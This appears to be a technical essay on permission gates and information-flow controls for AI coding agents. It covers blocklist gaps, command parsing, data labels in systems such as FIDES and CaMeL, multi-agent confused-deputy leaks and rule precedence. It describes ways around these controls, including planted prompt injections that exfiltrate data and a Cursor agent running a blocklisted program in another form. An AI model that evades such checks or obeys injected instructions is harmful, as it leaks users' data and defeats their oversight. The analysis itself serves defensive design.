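Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first is that rule writers don't know the commands they miss. Using data on how widely Debian users install each program, they found that for most operations, the rules were more likely to miss less popular commands. For deletion, popularity made almost no difference. The pattern fits ignorance, but it would also appear if rule writers knew of a rare command and didn't expect an agent to use it.

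The second explanation is that people who write the lists deliberately leave out commands with several uses, because blocking them would also block ordinary work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations were missing from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. If you picked one command at random from each group, the multi-purpose one would be missing from more lists about 65% of the time, so the difference is real but modest.

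One weakness of this test is that Chen and Lin added up the gaps for all seven operations, so a command that can perform three of them has three chances to count as a gap. Multi-purpose commands would therefore tend to score higher even if no author had left anything out on purpose. The comparison also includes only 144 commands, fewer than the average number missing for reading alone, so the two results must rest on different counts. Roy's compiler is better evidence that the explanation is sometimes right, because the reason for leaving that program available is known.

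The third explanation is that a command's other purpose hides its ability to perform the operation. Chen and Lin checked the short help pages that volunteers write for common commands. Among commands whose page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the others. They rejected the explanation and concluded that rule authors mostly miss commands whose abilities are openly documented.

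The percentages don't quite support that conclusion. Most commands whose help page doesn't mention deleting files can't delete files, so they could never have been gaps. A fairer test would include only commands that can perform an operation, and compare how often rule authors miss the documented and undocumented ones. Also, 5.7% of a very large group can be more commands than 40.1% of a small one. The figures do show that many gaps involve no trick, and that a patient rule author could have found them by reading short help pages.

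The remedy depends on why the gap exists. If the author didn't know a command could do what the rule forbids, adding the command to the rule closes the gap, but if the author left it out because it is useful, closing the gap means losing the command or restricting its arguments.

### Adding rules as gaps appear

Roy recorded what happened when he kept adding commands to a blocklist meant to protect the same two paths. He revised it four times in five weeks of ordinary use.

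| Version | Rules | Different command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

After the fourth revision, the compiler could still print the protected files. The last column makes the list look nearly complete, but it shows only when Roy ran out of commands to add. A user who judged the list by how rarely it needed a new name would have trusted it too soon.

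The fourth revision fixed a different kind of mistake. Each of Roy's rules paired one command with one of two targets, a directory or a single file, and fifteen commands had rules for the directory but not for the file. The rule language had no way to require the same protection for both, and no check compared the two lists. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of protected targets, which prevents this mistake but can't add commands that nobody has thought of. He also says the list is too long to check by reading.

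### Splitting a command into its parts

A shell can run several commands from one line. Suppose the user in the running example allows `run_script` for any script that begins with a file-listing command, and the model writes a script that lists the drafts and then deletes them. A gate that checks only the beginning of the script against the rule would let the whole script run.

Many products therefore parse the text into its separate commands. According to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, Gemini CLI splits a chain of commands, checks each part, and blocks the entire chain if any part is disallowed. Claude Code approves a compound command automatically only if every part qualifies, and its deny rules apply if any part matches, even one nested inside another command or a loop. With parsing, an allow rule for the first command no longer approves the rest, and a deny rule can match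 a forbidden command in the middle of a line.

Some shell scripts are too complex for a gate to split into separate commands, so it also needs a policy for handling those. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If the script uses variables, wildcards, loops or similar features, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single command. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command that it might otherwise have treated as read-only.

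Matching rules against a whole script, rather than against each of its parts, is safer for allow rules than for deny rules. If no allow rule matches the whole script, the gate doesn't approve it automatically, and the user loses only some convenience. But a deny rule written for one part may not match the whole script, and then the outcome depends on the gate's default.

Splitting also disrupts ordinary work. Roy counted 64 refused commands over seven weeks, and 54 of them were chains of commands in which only one command contained something the rules guarded against. In a typical case, the agent tried to delete an old build folder, configure the software and compile it again. The rule against deletion stopped all three steps. Only four of the 64 refusals concerned the protected files, although Roy's sorting method may have undercounted these.

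A gate can misread a command when it interprets the text differently from the shell. *Manage approvals and permissions*, Microsoft's guide for VS Code, warns that its parser might not identify every command and that it uses one shell's grammar to parse two others. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the difficulties of permission systems as "less about rules than about reading". One example it gives is a supposedly read-only command that runs another program.

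That last difficulty would remain even if the gate always parsed commands as the shell does. With a perfect parser, the gate could identify which programs a line starts and what arguments they receive, but not what each program does with those arguments. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents and found that all permitted some correctly parsed commands whose arguments led to forbidden effects. To do better, the gate would need a description of every program's options, and even that would not cover a program that runs instructions from a file.

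Claude Code recognizes a fixed set of wrappers, which are programs made to start other programs, and applies its rules to the program being started. It also doesn't let a broad allow rule approve certain options that delete files or run other commands. But somebody has to keep the list of wrappers up to date, and it doesn't include every program that can start another.

### What vendors claim for their rules

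The companies that make these products don't claim the rules are complete. Anthropic writes that a deny rule for a shell command covers the way Claude usually writes it and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". In VS Code, setting a command to `false` makes the program ask the user instead of blocking the command.

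Anthropic has the same difficulty with the list that determines which overbroad allow rules Claude Code suspends in auto mode. Chen and Lin found a program missing from this list and reported it to Anthropic. A user's broad allow rule for that program would have stayed active, and the classifier would not have reviewed the commands the rule approved. Anthropic had already written of this mechanism that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

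The classifier is meant to judge what an action would do rather than how its text looks. For example, if the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script.

Gaps also cause trouble without any attacker. In July 2025 the Cursor user tumeden reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that the agent had run a program on the user's blocklist by writing the command in a form the list didn't match. The user had blocked the program because it was annoying when the agent started a server uninvited. The agent may have written the command that way only because it is the usual way to start the server with a particular setting.

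Cursor removed its blocklist for automatically run commands in favour of allowlists in version 1.3 in 2025, and its *Changelog* lists the change as a security improvement. Other companies have kept theirs. Google has deprecated an older Gemini CLI setting for excluding commands, but it tells users to write deny rules in the policy engine instead. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company itself uses command rules to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval and to block or review specific dangerous ones.

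According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, its recommended mode now runs calls on the allowlist immediately, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the remaining calls to a classifier. Users can still describe what they want blocked, but in ordinary English. In one of Cursor's examples, the user asks for approval before every command that modifies resources in Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. The user doesn't have to list the commands that have this effect, but the classifier has to recognise them, and Cursor warns that it can allow a call the user would have blocked.

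## When permitted calls add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the folder in the running example also contains `salaries.txt`, which must stay inside the company. The user asks the agent to check the file for errors, which is a proper use of `files_read` that R1 allows. Later in the session, the user asks the agent to write to a supplier about the coming week. R3 triggers a prompt, and the user approves because this is a proper use of `mail_send`. If the message mentions what two employees earn, the agent has disclosed part of a confidential file without breaking any rule.

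A longer blocklist can't fix this, because the user wants the agent to make both calls, as long as it doesn't put the file's contents in the message.

### Gates that keep no record

The gate in the running example checks each call alone. Suppose the agent reads a public price list in one session and `salaries.txt` in another. In both, it then requests the same call, a message to the supplier with the text "The figure is 48,000". The message is harmless in the first session and discloses a salary in the second. The gate's only input is the call, so it makes the same decision in both sessions and either permits the disclosure or blocks a harmless message. A gate that matches only tool names can't distinguish between messages at all, so it has to block all mail or permit the disclosure.

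The user could deny the agent access to `salaries.txt`. That rule requires no memory of earlier calls, but it would prevent the agent from checking the file. A rule could also search messages for words such as "salary", but the message above doesn't contain any. An ask rule passes the decision to a person, who can remember earlier calls, but the prompt describes only the message, not what the agent read earlier.

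If the gate did keep a record of calls, the user could list the forbidden pairs. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of distinct tools, which is 30 for the six tools in the running example and 992 for 32 tools. There are 120 ordered triples for six tools and 29,760 for 32. Most combinations are harmless, but somebody has to check each one, and a 33rd tool adds 64 pairs. A list of pairs is also too crude, because a rule against `files_read` followed by `mail_send` would stop the agent from mailing anybody after it read the price list.

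Describing what each tool can do with data takes fewer rules. In the running example, `files_read` and `run_script` can obtain private data, while `mail_send`, `web_fetch` and `run_script` can send it out (a web request can carry data in its address). Only five of the 30 pairs combine a source with a different tool that can send, and one rule about sources and senders covers all five. `run_script` can also do both in a single call.

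### Rules that depend on the past

One bit of memory is enough to enforce a simple rule about the order of actions. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor with two states. It starts in the "no file read" state and switches to the other when the program reads a file. From then on, the monitor halts the program if the program tries to send a message. A gate could similarly let an agent send mail only until it reads its first confidential file.

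Schneider studied monitors, such as firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where any violation is apparent after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later ones. "No sending after reading" is a safety property because the monitor can recognise the violation when the program tries to send.

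"No confidential information may reach a message" is a different sort of policy. Whether information flowed from `salaries.txt` into a message depends on whether changing the file would have changed the message. A monitor observes only the actual run, so to guarantee that no information flowed, it must enforce a stricter rule that also blocks harmless messages. Under the one-bit rule, for example, an agent that has read `salaries.txt` can't tell the supplier that Monday's meeting is at ten.

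A milder version limits later access according to earlier access. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised a rule that financial firms used for analysts who advise competing companies. The firm groups its clients' files by company and puts competing companies into the same class. An analyst may open the files of at most one company in each class. A new analyst can start with any company. After opening Oil Company A's files, they may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table of which files each user has opened.

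That table doesn't stop two people from leaking information together. Suppose one analyst may read Oil Company A and Bank A, while another may read Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that a user may not write to one company's files while able to read another's, unless somebody has disguised the other company's information. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, pointed out that this rule is so strict that a user could write to only one object, and only early in the system's life, and proposed a version that adds new walls as information moves.

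An agent can create the same indirect route by itself. It can read `salaries.txt`, write a summary to `notes.txt`, and mail the notes a week later in a new session. If the gate clears its record at the end of each session, the record would not show that the notes came from `salaries.txt`.

Firewalls went through a similar change. A stateless firewall checks each packet on its own, so to let in replies from websites, it has to accept any packet that looks like a reply. A stateful firewall records each connection that a machine inside the network opens, and accepts an incoming packet only if it belongs to one of those connections. This works well because a packet's addresses and port numbers identify its connection. A call to `mail_send` has no field that identifies the files its text came from, so an agent's gate has to get that information another way.

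### One agent asks another

A record is also incomplete if it covers only one agent. Brewer and Nash insisted that their table record access by person rather than by program, since an analyst could otherwise use two programs to open two competitors' files. Many agents now delegate parts of a task to helper agents that have different tools. If the main agent reads `salaries.txt` and asks a helper to send the results, the helper's gate has no record that the file was read.

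Limits on quantity can fail in the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two helpers, each of which may buy one, and they buy two. To prevent this, the helpers must share a record, and each must reserve the purchase in it before buying.

Delegation can also give a request more power than the requester has. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics about its own use. The folder also held the computer's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.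 Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it acted for the user with permissions that came from somebody else, and it had no way to specify which permissions to use for which file.

A helper agent with `mail_send` can become a confused deputy if it accepts requests from an agent that isn't allowed to send mail. The gate checks only whether the helper may send mail, so it allows the call. To prevent this, the gate would also need to check who originally made the request and where the contents came from.

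### Labels on tools

The simplest way to supply such information is to attach a label to each tool. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DSCC that does this. Each tool has a policy that rates the most sensitive data it handles as public, internal, confidential or restricted. The policy also states whether the tool sends data outside the organisation, whether its data must stay inside, which parts of the network it may run in, how long a session may last, and which standard security controls apply.

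Before a session starts, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and keeps the strictest value of each setting. For example, the session takes the highest sensitivity and the shortest time limit of any tool, so adding a tool can never loosen the session's restrictions. If the combination includes confidential data and a tool that sends data out, DSCC does not start the session.

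DSCC has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. In taint mode, a tool with lower clearance may also be used, but the session remains highly sensitive. The researchers wrote 16 policies for 32 tools, 22 of them modeled on a coding agent's tools, and counted how many combinations DSCC refuses.

| Combination | Total | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
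|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Unordered triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

Three tools can conflict even when no two of them do. If one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, then any two have a zone in common, but there is no zone where all three may run.

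The researchers acknowledge that the percentages describe only this catalogue. They didn't measure how many attacks DSCC would stop or how many useful tasks it would prevent, though the catalogue suggests it would prevent many. Clearance mode refuses 44 pairs of policies only because their levels differ, and taint mode, which doesn't require levels to match, allows them. For example, the tool for reading files is confidential and the tool for asking the user a question is internal, so an agent in clearance mode could not have both. The policy for sending email is incompatible with every other policy in both modes. An agent with `files_read` and `mail_send` would never start, even if it only needed to send a message before reading a file, because DSCC treats both orders the same.

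Chris Schneider and colleagues argue that people can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task but cannot take back a disclosure. This is true of a single task, but if the system refuses most combinations, people may well lower the labels until their work goes through. Under the proposal, tool developers write the policies and a central security team sets minimum levels, partly because developers benefit from permissive policies.

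A wrong label can also let an agent disclose data. The catalogue labels its shell tool as keeping data inside the organisation, so taint mode lets an agent combine it with the file reader. Unless something else blocks the shell's network access, the agent can use it to send a file anywhere, and DSCC would not treat the call as outbound.

DSCC also has a run-time part that looks up the sensitivity of each file or record when the agent opens it. In one of three demonstrations, an agent reads public documents and then queries salary data, so DSCC marks the session confidential. When the agent later tries to upload to a cloud service, DSCC blocks the call and ends the session. In another, an agent uses only public data, and DSCC lets it post its summary. But under the catalogue's own policies, the check at the start would have refused the tools in all three demonstrations, including the harmless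 one. The run-time part looks more useful than the initial check, but three demonstrations are little evidence.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that relies less on what a tool's maker declares. The system examines a tool's description, operating-system calls, behaviour in a mock environment and, if available, source code. It turns the results into facts, such as "this tool reads database records", and applies logical rules to them. One rule can forbid sending data to an outside service after reading sensitive data, whatever the tools are called.

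One test of the rules used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. The full rules gave the intended answer in all 20. A version of the system without the rules about combinations still judged all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight sequences. In one sequence, the agent reads database records with a harmless tool, then sends them to an outside service by using another harmless tool to update a project on GitHub.

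This clearly illustrates why rules about single calls aren't enough. It isn't a good estimate of how the system would do elsewhere, because the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules. They acknowledge this, and add that most of the work went into writing the rules and the exceptions for legitimate behaviour.

The facts about the tools were also imperfect. In a separate test on 16 tools, eight of them malicious, the logical rules used all the available evidence and still admitted one malicious tool with restrictions. They also rejected two harmless tools and restricted the other six harmless ones. If the examination of a tool misses something it does, a rule that depends on that fact never applies.

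### Labels on data

A label on a tool can't distinguish `salaries.txt` from a price list. Labels on the data can. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that attaches labels to everything an agent reads. One part of a label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result:

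readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Before a message goes out, the gate checks that every recipient is on the list. Suppose the user, Ana, has a plan that Ben and Carla may also read, and a salary file that only she and Ben may read.

| Call | Who may read the conversation afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `files_read` on the plan | Ana, Ben, Carla | allow |
| `files_read` on the salaries | Ana, Ben | allow |
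| `mail_send` to Ben | Ana, Ben | allow |
| `mail_send` to Carla | Ana, Ben | refuse |

The program gives each of the model's replies the combined label of everything in the conversation it sent to the model, because nobody can reliably say which parts influenced the reply. The arguments and result of the next tool call inherit that label. The label therefore stays the same even if the agent rewrites, translates or averages the salaries.

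The other part of the label records whether the data is trusted, and data that combines trusted and untrusted sources is labeled untrusted. FIDES can require that an important call, such as a payment, depend only on trusted data. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, reading the email makes the conversation untrusted, and the gate blocks the forwarding.

These labels spread quickly. Carla can't receive a message about the plan once the salaries are in the conversation, even if the message doesn't mention them. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels from inputs that didn't influence the output.

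FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the main model. If a tool's result would tighten the label, the program stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later call, and the program fills in the contents and their label just before the check. If a task requires reading the contents, such as summarizing them, the program uses a second model that has no tools. It stores the summary in another variable with the same restrictions, so the main conversation's label doesn't tighten and Carla can get her message.

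Sometimes the main model needs information from the hidden data. For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar entry if any email requests a meeting. FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no, and a policy may let the agent act on that answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a single bit can't carry a hidden instruction. But Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still decide something important, such as whether somebody has approved a draft for release. The gate also has to check whether the source has the authority to answer.

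FIDES doesn't try to stop every flow of information. An observer who sees which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may still be able to infer something about the hidden data. Costa and colleagues write that preventing this would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible call after the agent reads a secret. By Fred Schneider's result, a designer has to block some harmless messages or accept a weaker guarantee, and FIDES does some of each.

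The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with attacks hidden in the data. With the checks on, no attack that violated the policy succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent, using GPT-4o, completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
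| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right next step depends on what the data contains, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks. But much of the loss came from the model's trouble with variables. Even with the checks off, FIDES completed only 65.0% of banking tasks. With the checks on, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, though both models are now old.

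The security result depends on the labels being right. Whoever sets up FIDES writes wrapper code around each tool to label what it returns. For this test, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows what the checks can do with correct labels, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

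### Plans fixed in advance

CaMeL, another system from 2025, makes the agent choose its calls before it reads any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment, and writes a short program that contains all the tool calls. A second model without tools processes the data. As the program runs, an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each call. Malicious text can influence which planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a call.

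People still have to write the policies about who may receive what. CaMeL also needs a description of how each tool formats its results, because the first model has to write code to handle them before seeing any. The tasks it fails are mostly those where the agent can't tell that it needs another step until it has looked at the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several agents are safe together if each uses CaMeL. In their system, one agent reads a database, another sends messages, and an orchestrator directs both. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handled the text as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which made much the same mistake as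 Hardy's compiler by treating the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details out.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels for communicating. One carries instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees that data. Across five models, with 949 attempted attacks for each, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

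The problem may be more common than the small middle figure suggests, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it could target it. The tests also ran without any data policies, so although they show that attackers couldn't add calls, they don't show that confidential data didn't leak.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, using CaMeL for each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to cope better with having to plan ahead, so the losses will probably keep shrinking, though a plan can't anticipate everything.

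CaMeL's interpreter can also mislabel a value as trusted. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined it. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same fault.

### Missing and wrong labels

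Most tools come without labels, so a system needs a default for unlabelled data, just as a gate needs one for unmatched calls. *APPA* (2026) lets data from unlabelled tools pass through intermediate steps so that work doesn't stop too early. *SafeFlow* (2026) rejects any output with an unrecognised label and holds back the release that depends on it. APPA's approach is easier to introduce in a company with hundreds of tools, while SafeFlow's is safer if people add the missing labels.

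A label that is too strict can block more than one call. *SPA* (2026) combines the labels of all the arguments, so a single argument with too little trust makes it reject the call and the whole plan. The user at least finds out that something went wrong. When a label is too loose, the gate allows the disclosure and nobody sees a warning. Labels also go out of date when a tool's behaviour changes. Zhou and Zhang point out that if a tool begins forwarding data to an outside service, checks based on its old description may miss the disclosure.

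*Sightline* tries to make labels less strict by estimating which inputs influenced an output and dropping the labels of the rest. In its main test, a policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls, while three other estimation methods let through between 0.3 and 1.0 calls on average. *Sightline* kept the labels of almost all the inputs that mattered in attacks, but an estimate of this kind lacks some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

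People will also want exceptions, since a company sometimes sends salary data to an outside accountant. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which each sensitive record is registered in advance with its owner and permitted recipients, and a summary of two records needs permission for both. If the recipient is unknown, the system refers the release to a separate approval step. If that step is a prompt to the user, it has the same weakness as any other prompt, though the gate can now show the user that the message contains material from `salaries.txt`.

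## What happens when several rules match one call

In the running example, three rules match a call to `files_delete`. R1 allows it, R2 denies it, and R4 refers it to a person. The gate can do only one of these, so it needs a precedence method, a way to pick one decision when several rules match.

Overlapping rules can be deliberate. A user who wants the agent to do anything with files except delete them will naturally write a broad allow rule and a narrower deny rule. But products differ in how they decide which rule takes precedence, so the same rules can produce different results.

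### Choosing by position

Most firewalls apply the first rule that matches, according to *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro, 2019). Some coding agents do the same. JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* gives an example for the company's agent Junie CLI, with two rules about npm, a program that manages JavaScript packages. The first rule makes Junie CLI ask before npm installs anything, and the second allows all npm commands. If the order were reversed, the broad rule would match every installation first and the ask rule would have no effect.

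The coding agent Amp also uses first match in its older rule format, which it still supports through a plugin. Amp's *Permissions Reference* tells users to put a catch-all rule at the end of the list, but Amp's command for adding a rule puts it at the beginning, so the newest rule takes precedence. In one example from Amp's *How We Think About Permissions*, the user adds a rule that allows every command for Terraform, a program that manages cloud infrastructure, and then one that rejects its destructive commands. This works because the second rule ends up above the first. If the user typed the same rules into the settings file in the same order, Amp would reach the allow rule first and run the destructive commands.

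OpenCode uses the last match, so broad rules go first and exceptions follow. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, every agent starts with four rules:

1. Allow everything.
2. Ask before reading a file whose name ends in `.env`.
3. Ask before reading a file whose name contains `.env.`.
4. Allow reading a file whose name ends in `.env.example`.

Files called `.env` often hold passwords, while `.env.example` is usually a template without real ones. Rules 2 and 3 are exceptions to rule 1, and rule 4 is an exception to rule 3. If one operation touches several files, OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each file and applies the strictest result. It therefore refuses a whole patch if the rules deny a change to any file in it.

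In Gemini CLI, the user gives each rule a number from 0 to 999, and the matching rule with the highest number applies, regardless of its position. An administrator's rules take precedence over the user's, whatever their numbers.

### Choosing by decision

Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. The code editor Zed, according to its *Tool Permissions*, first checks a few built-in rules that protect critical folders from deletion and that no setting can override. It then follows the same order as Claude Code.

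According to OpenAI, Codex finds all the matching rules and applies the strictest decision. This always gives the same result as Claude Code's order, because the first match in that order is also the strictest.

Docker and Microsoft give allow rules priority over ask rules. If a call matches both and no deny rule, they let it run, whereas Claude Code would ask the user. Microsoft chose this order so that a user who has already checked a tool can add an allow rule for one conversation and skip the approvals. Docker warns that an ask rule doesn't override a matching allow rule, and advises users who want a prompt to narrow or remove the allow rule.

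Ask rules in Docker's software are weaker still. An ask rule from a configuration file takes effect only in strict mode or in a session where nobody has chosen a mode. Otherwise, the mode's own behavior applies. If R3 were in the file and the session were in autonomous mode, the agent would send mail without a prompt. An ask rule that the user sets during the session prompts in every mode.

Copilot CLI has separate settings for blocking calls and for hiding tools, and they resolve conflicts differently. For blocking, deny rules always override allow rules, even if the user has turned on the option to allow everything. For hiding, the user can list available tools, excluded tools, or both, but if both lists are set, Copilot CLI ignores the exclusions. Suppose a user makes all three file tools available and excludes `files_delete`. The model can still see `files_delete`, although a separate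 deny rule would block calls to it. A user who knows that deny rules override allow rules could easily expect exclusions to override the list of available tools.

### The running example under each method

Each general method is equivalent to putting the rules in a particular order and applying the first one that matches. For last match, that order is the original list reversed, and for choosing by decision, it is the list sorted by decision. The table shows each method's order for R1 to R4, with the rule that decides each call in brackets. It leaves out other differences between the products, such as which wildcards they accept.

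| Method | Order of checking | `files_delete` | `files_read` | `mail_send` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match | R1, R2, R3, R4 | allow (R1) | allow (R1) | ask (R3) |
| Last match | R4, R3, R2, R1 | ask (R4) | ask (R4) | ask (R4) |
| Deny, allow, ask | R2, R1, R3, R4 | deny (R2) | allow (R1) | ask (R3) |
| Deny, ask, allow, or strictest wins | R2, R3, R4, R1 | deny (R2) | ask (R4) | ask (R3) |

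Only `mail_send` gets the same decision under every method. The user presumably wanted the decisions in the third row, which uses the method the running example has followed so far. With last match, R4 decides every call and the other three rules have no effect. With Claude Code's order, the agent can't delete anything, but it also has to ask before it reads a file, because R4 is checked before R1.

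Reordering the list fixes the first two rows. A first-match gate gives the intended decisions if the user moves R2 to the top, and a last-match gate does so if the order is R4, R1, R3, R2. Reordering has no effect in the fourth row, where the user has to delete R4 and rely on the product's default for calls that R1, R2 and R3 don't match.

### Five anomalies from firewall research

Network engineers have names for the ways two rules can interfere. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) defines five anomalies for a single first-match firewall. In the table, rule A comes before rule B in the list, and M(A) is the set of packets or calls that A matches.

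| Anomaly | Condition | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | The decisions differ and M(B) ⊆ M(A), so B never decides anything | error |
| Generalisation | The decisions differ and M(A) ⊂ M(B), so A is an exception to B | warning |
| Correlation | The decisions differ, and each rule matches some of what the other matches but not all of it | warning |
| Redundancy | The decisions are the same, and removing one of the rules changes no outcome | error |
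| Irrelevance | Nothing that could reach the firewall matches the rule | neither |

Shadowing is the most serious problem, and Al-Shaer and colleagues call it a critical error. Suppose the user in the running example learns that `files_write` can empty a finished report and adds R5 (deny `files_write`) to the end of the list. Under first match, R1 matches every call to `files_write`, so R5 never takes effect and the agent keeps writing files without prompting the user.

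Generalisation is shadowing with the order reversed, and is usually deliberate. R4 generalises R1 and R2 because it applies "ask" to every tool, while they make exceptions for some. Al-Shaer and colleagues classify generalisation as only a warning because administrators often write exceptions this way. A program can't determine from the rules alone whether an exception is intentional.

Correlation also gets a warning. When two rules overlap only in part, their order determines what happens to the calls that both match, and you can't tell the outcome from either rule alone. R1 and R2 overlap this way: only R1 matches `files_read`, only R2 would match a tool called `mail_delete`, and both match `files_delete`. Swapping them changes the decision about `files_delete` from allow to deny.

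The running example also has a redundant rule, R3. It makes the gate ask about `mail_send`, but without it the gate would reach R4 and ask anyway. An earlier, narrower rule with the same decision as a later one is redundant only if no rule between them would decide any of its calls differently. If the user inserted a rule between R3 and R4 that allowed `mail_*`, R3 would no longer be redundant, because without it a first-match gate would allow `mail_send`.

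A rule is irrelevant to a firewall if traffic between the addresses it names never passes through that firewall. Likewise, a rule is irrelevant to a tool gate if it matches no tool the agent has. R2 became irrelevant when the maker of the files server renamed `files_delete` to `files_remove`. A program can also make a valid-looking rule irrelevant by ignoring it. Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file that names an MCP tool and has parentheses after the name, so a user can't use the file to deny an MCP tool only for certain arguments. It lists the skipped rule when an interactive session starts. Gemini CLI currently ignores all the policies in a project's own folder, which Google acknowledges is a fault.

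The severity ratings don't carry over to agents very well. Al-Shaer and colleagues treat redundancy as an error because each extra rule slows filtering. A busy firewall checks an enormous number of packets, but an agent makes a call every few seconds at most, and checking another rule takes almost no time. R3 is also a useful backup, because it will still prompt for mail if the user deletes R4 for prompting too often.

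Irrelevance deserves a higher rating than Al-Shaer and colleagues gave it. They object to it for the same reason, that the rule adds work and achieves nothing. But an irrelevant deny rule may once have blocked a tool. After the renaming, R2's irrelevance is the only sign in the rule list that the agent can delete files again.

### Patterns that partly overlap

Al-Shaer and colleagues compare rules one field at a time and assume that any two values of the same field are equal, nested or disjoint. For example, if two blocks of internet addresses differ, either one is inside the other or they don't overlap at all. Port ranges can partly overlap, so the researchers split those ranges first. If one rule covers ports 1 to 100 and another covers 50 to 150, they divide the second range into 50 to 100, which is inside the first rule's range, and 101 to 150, which is outside it.

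Tool patterns with a single wildcard at the end satisfy the assumption, because two of them never partly overlap. Everything that matches `files_re*` also matches `files_*`, since the longer prefix begins with the shorter one. If neither prefix begins with the other, no name can match both patterns. Codex's command rules work the same way, because each gives the first few words of a command. A Codex pattern may list alternatives for a word, and two such lists can partly overlap, but the user can split each rule into one rule per alternative, much as Al-Shaer and colleagues split port ranges.

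R1 (`files_*`) and R2 (`*_delete`) break the assumption because they conflict in a single field, the tool's name, where one has its wildcard at the end and the other at the beginning. In the firewall model, correlation requires at least two fields, with one rule narrower in the first and the other narrower in the second. Tool rules can conflict this way too. For example, one rule might allow all `files_*` tools in the `drafts` folder while another denies `files_write` everywhere, and both match a call that writes a draft.

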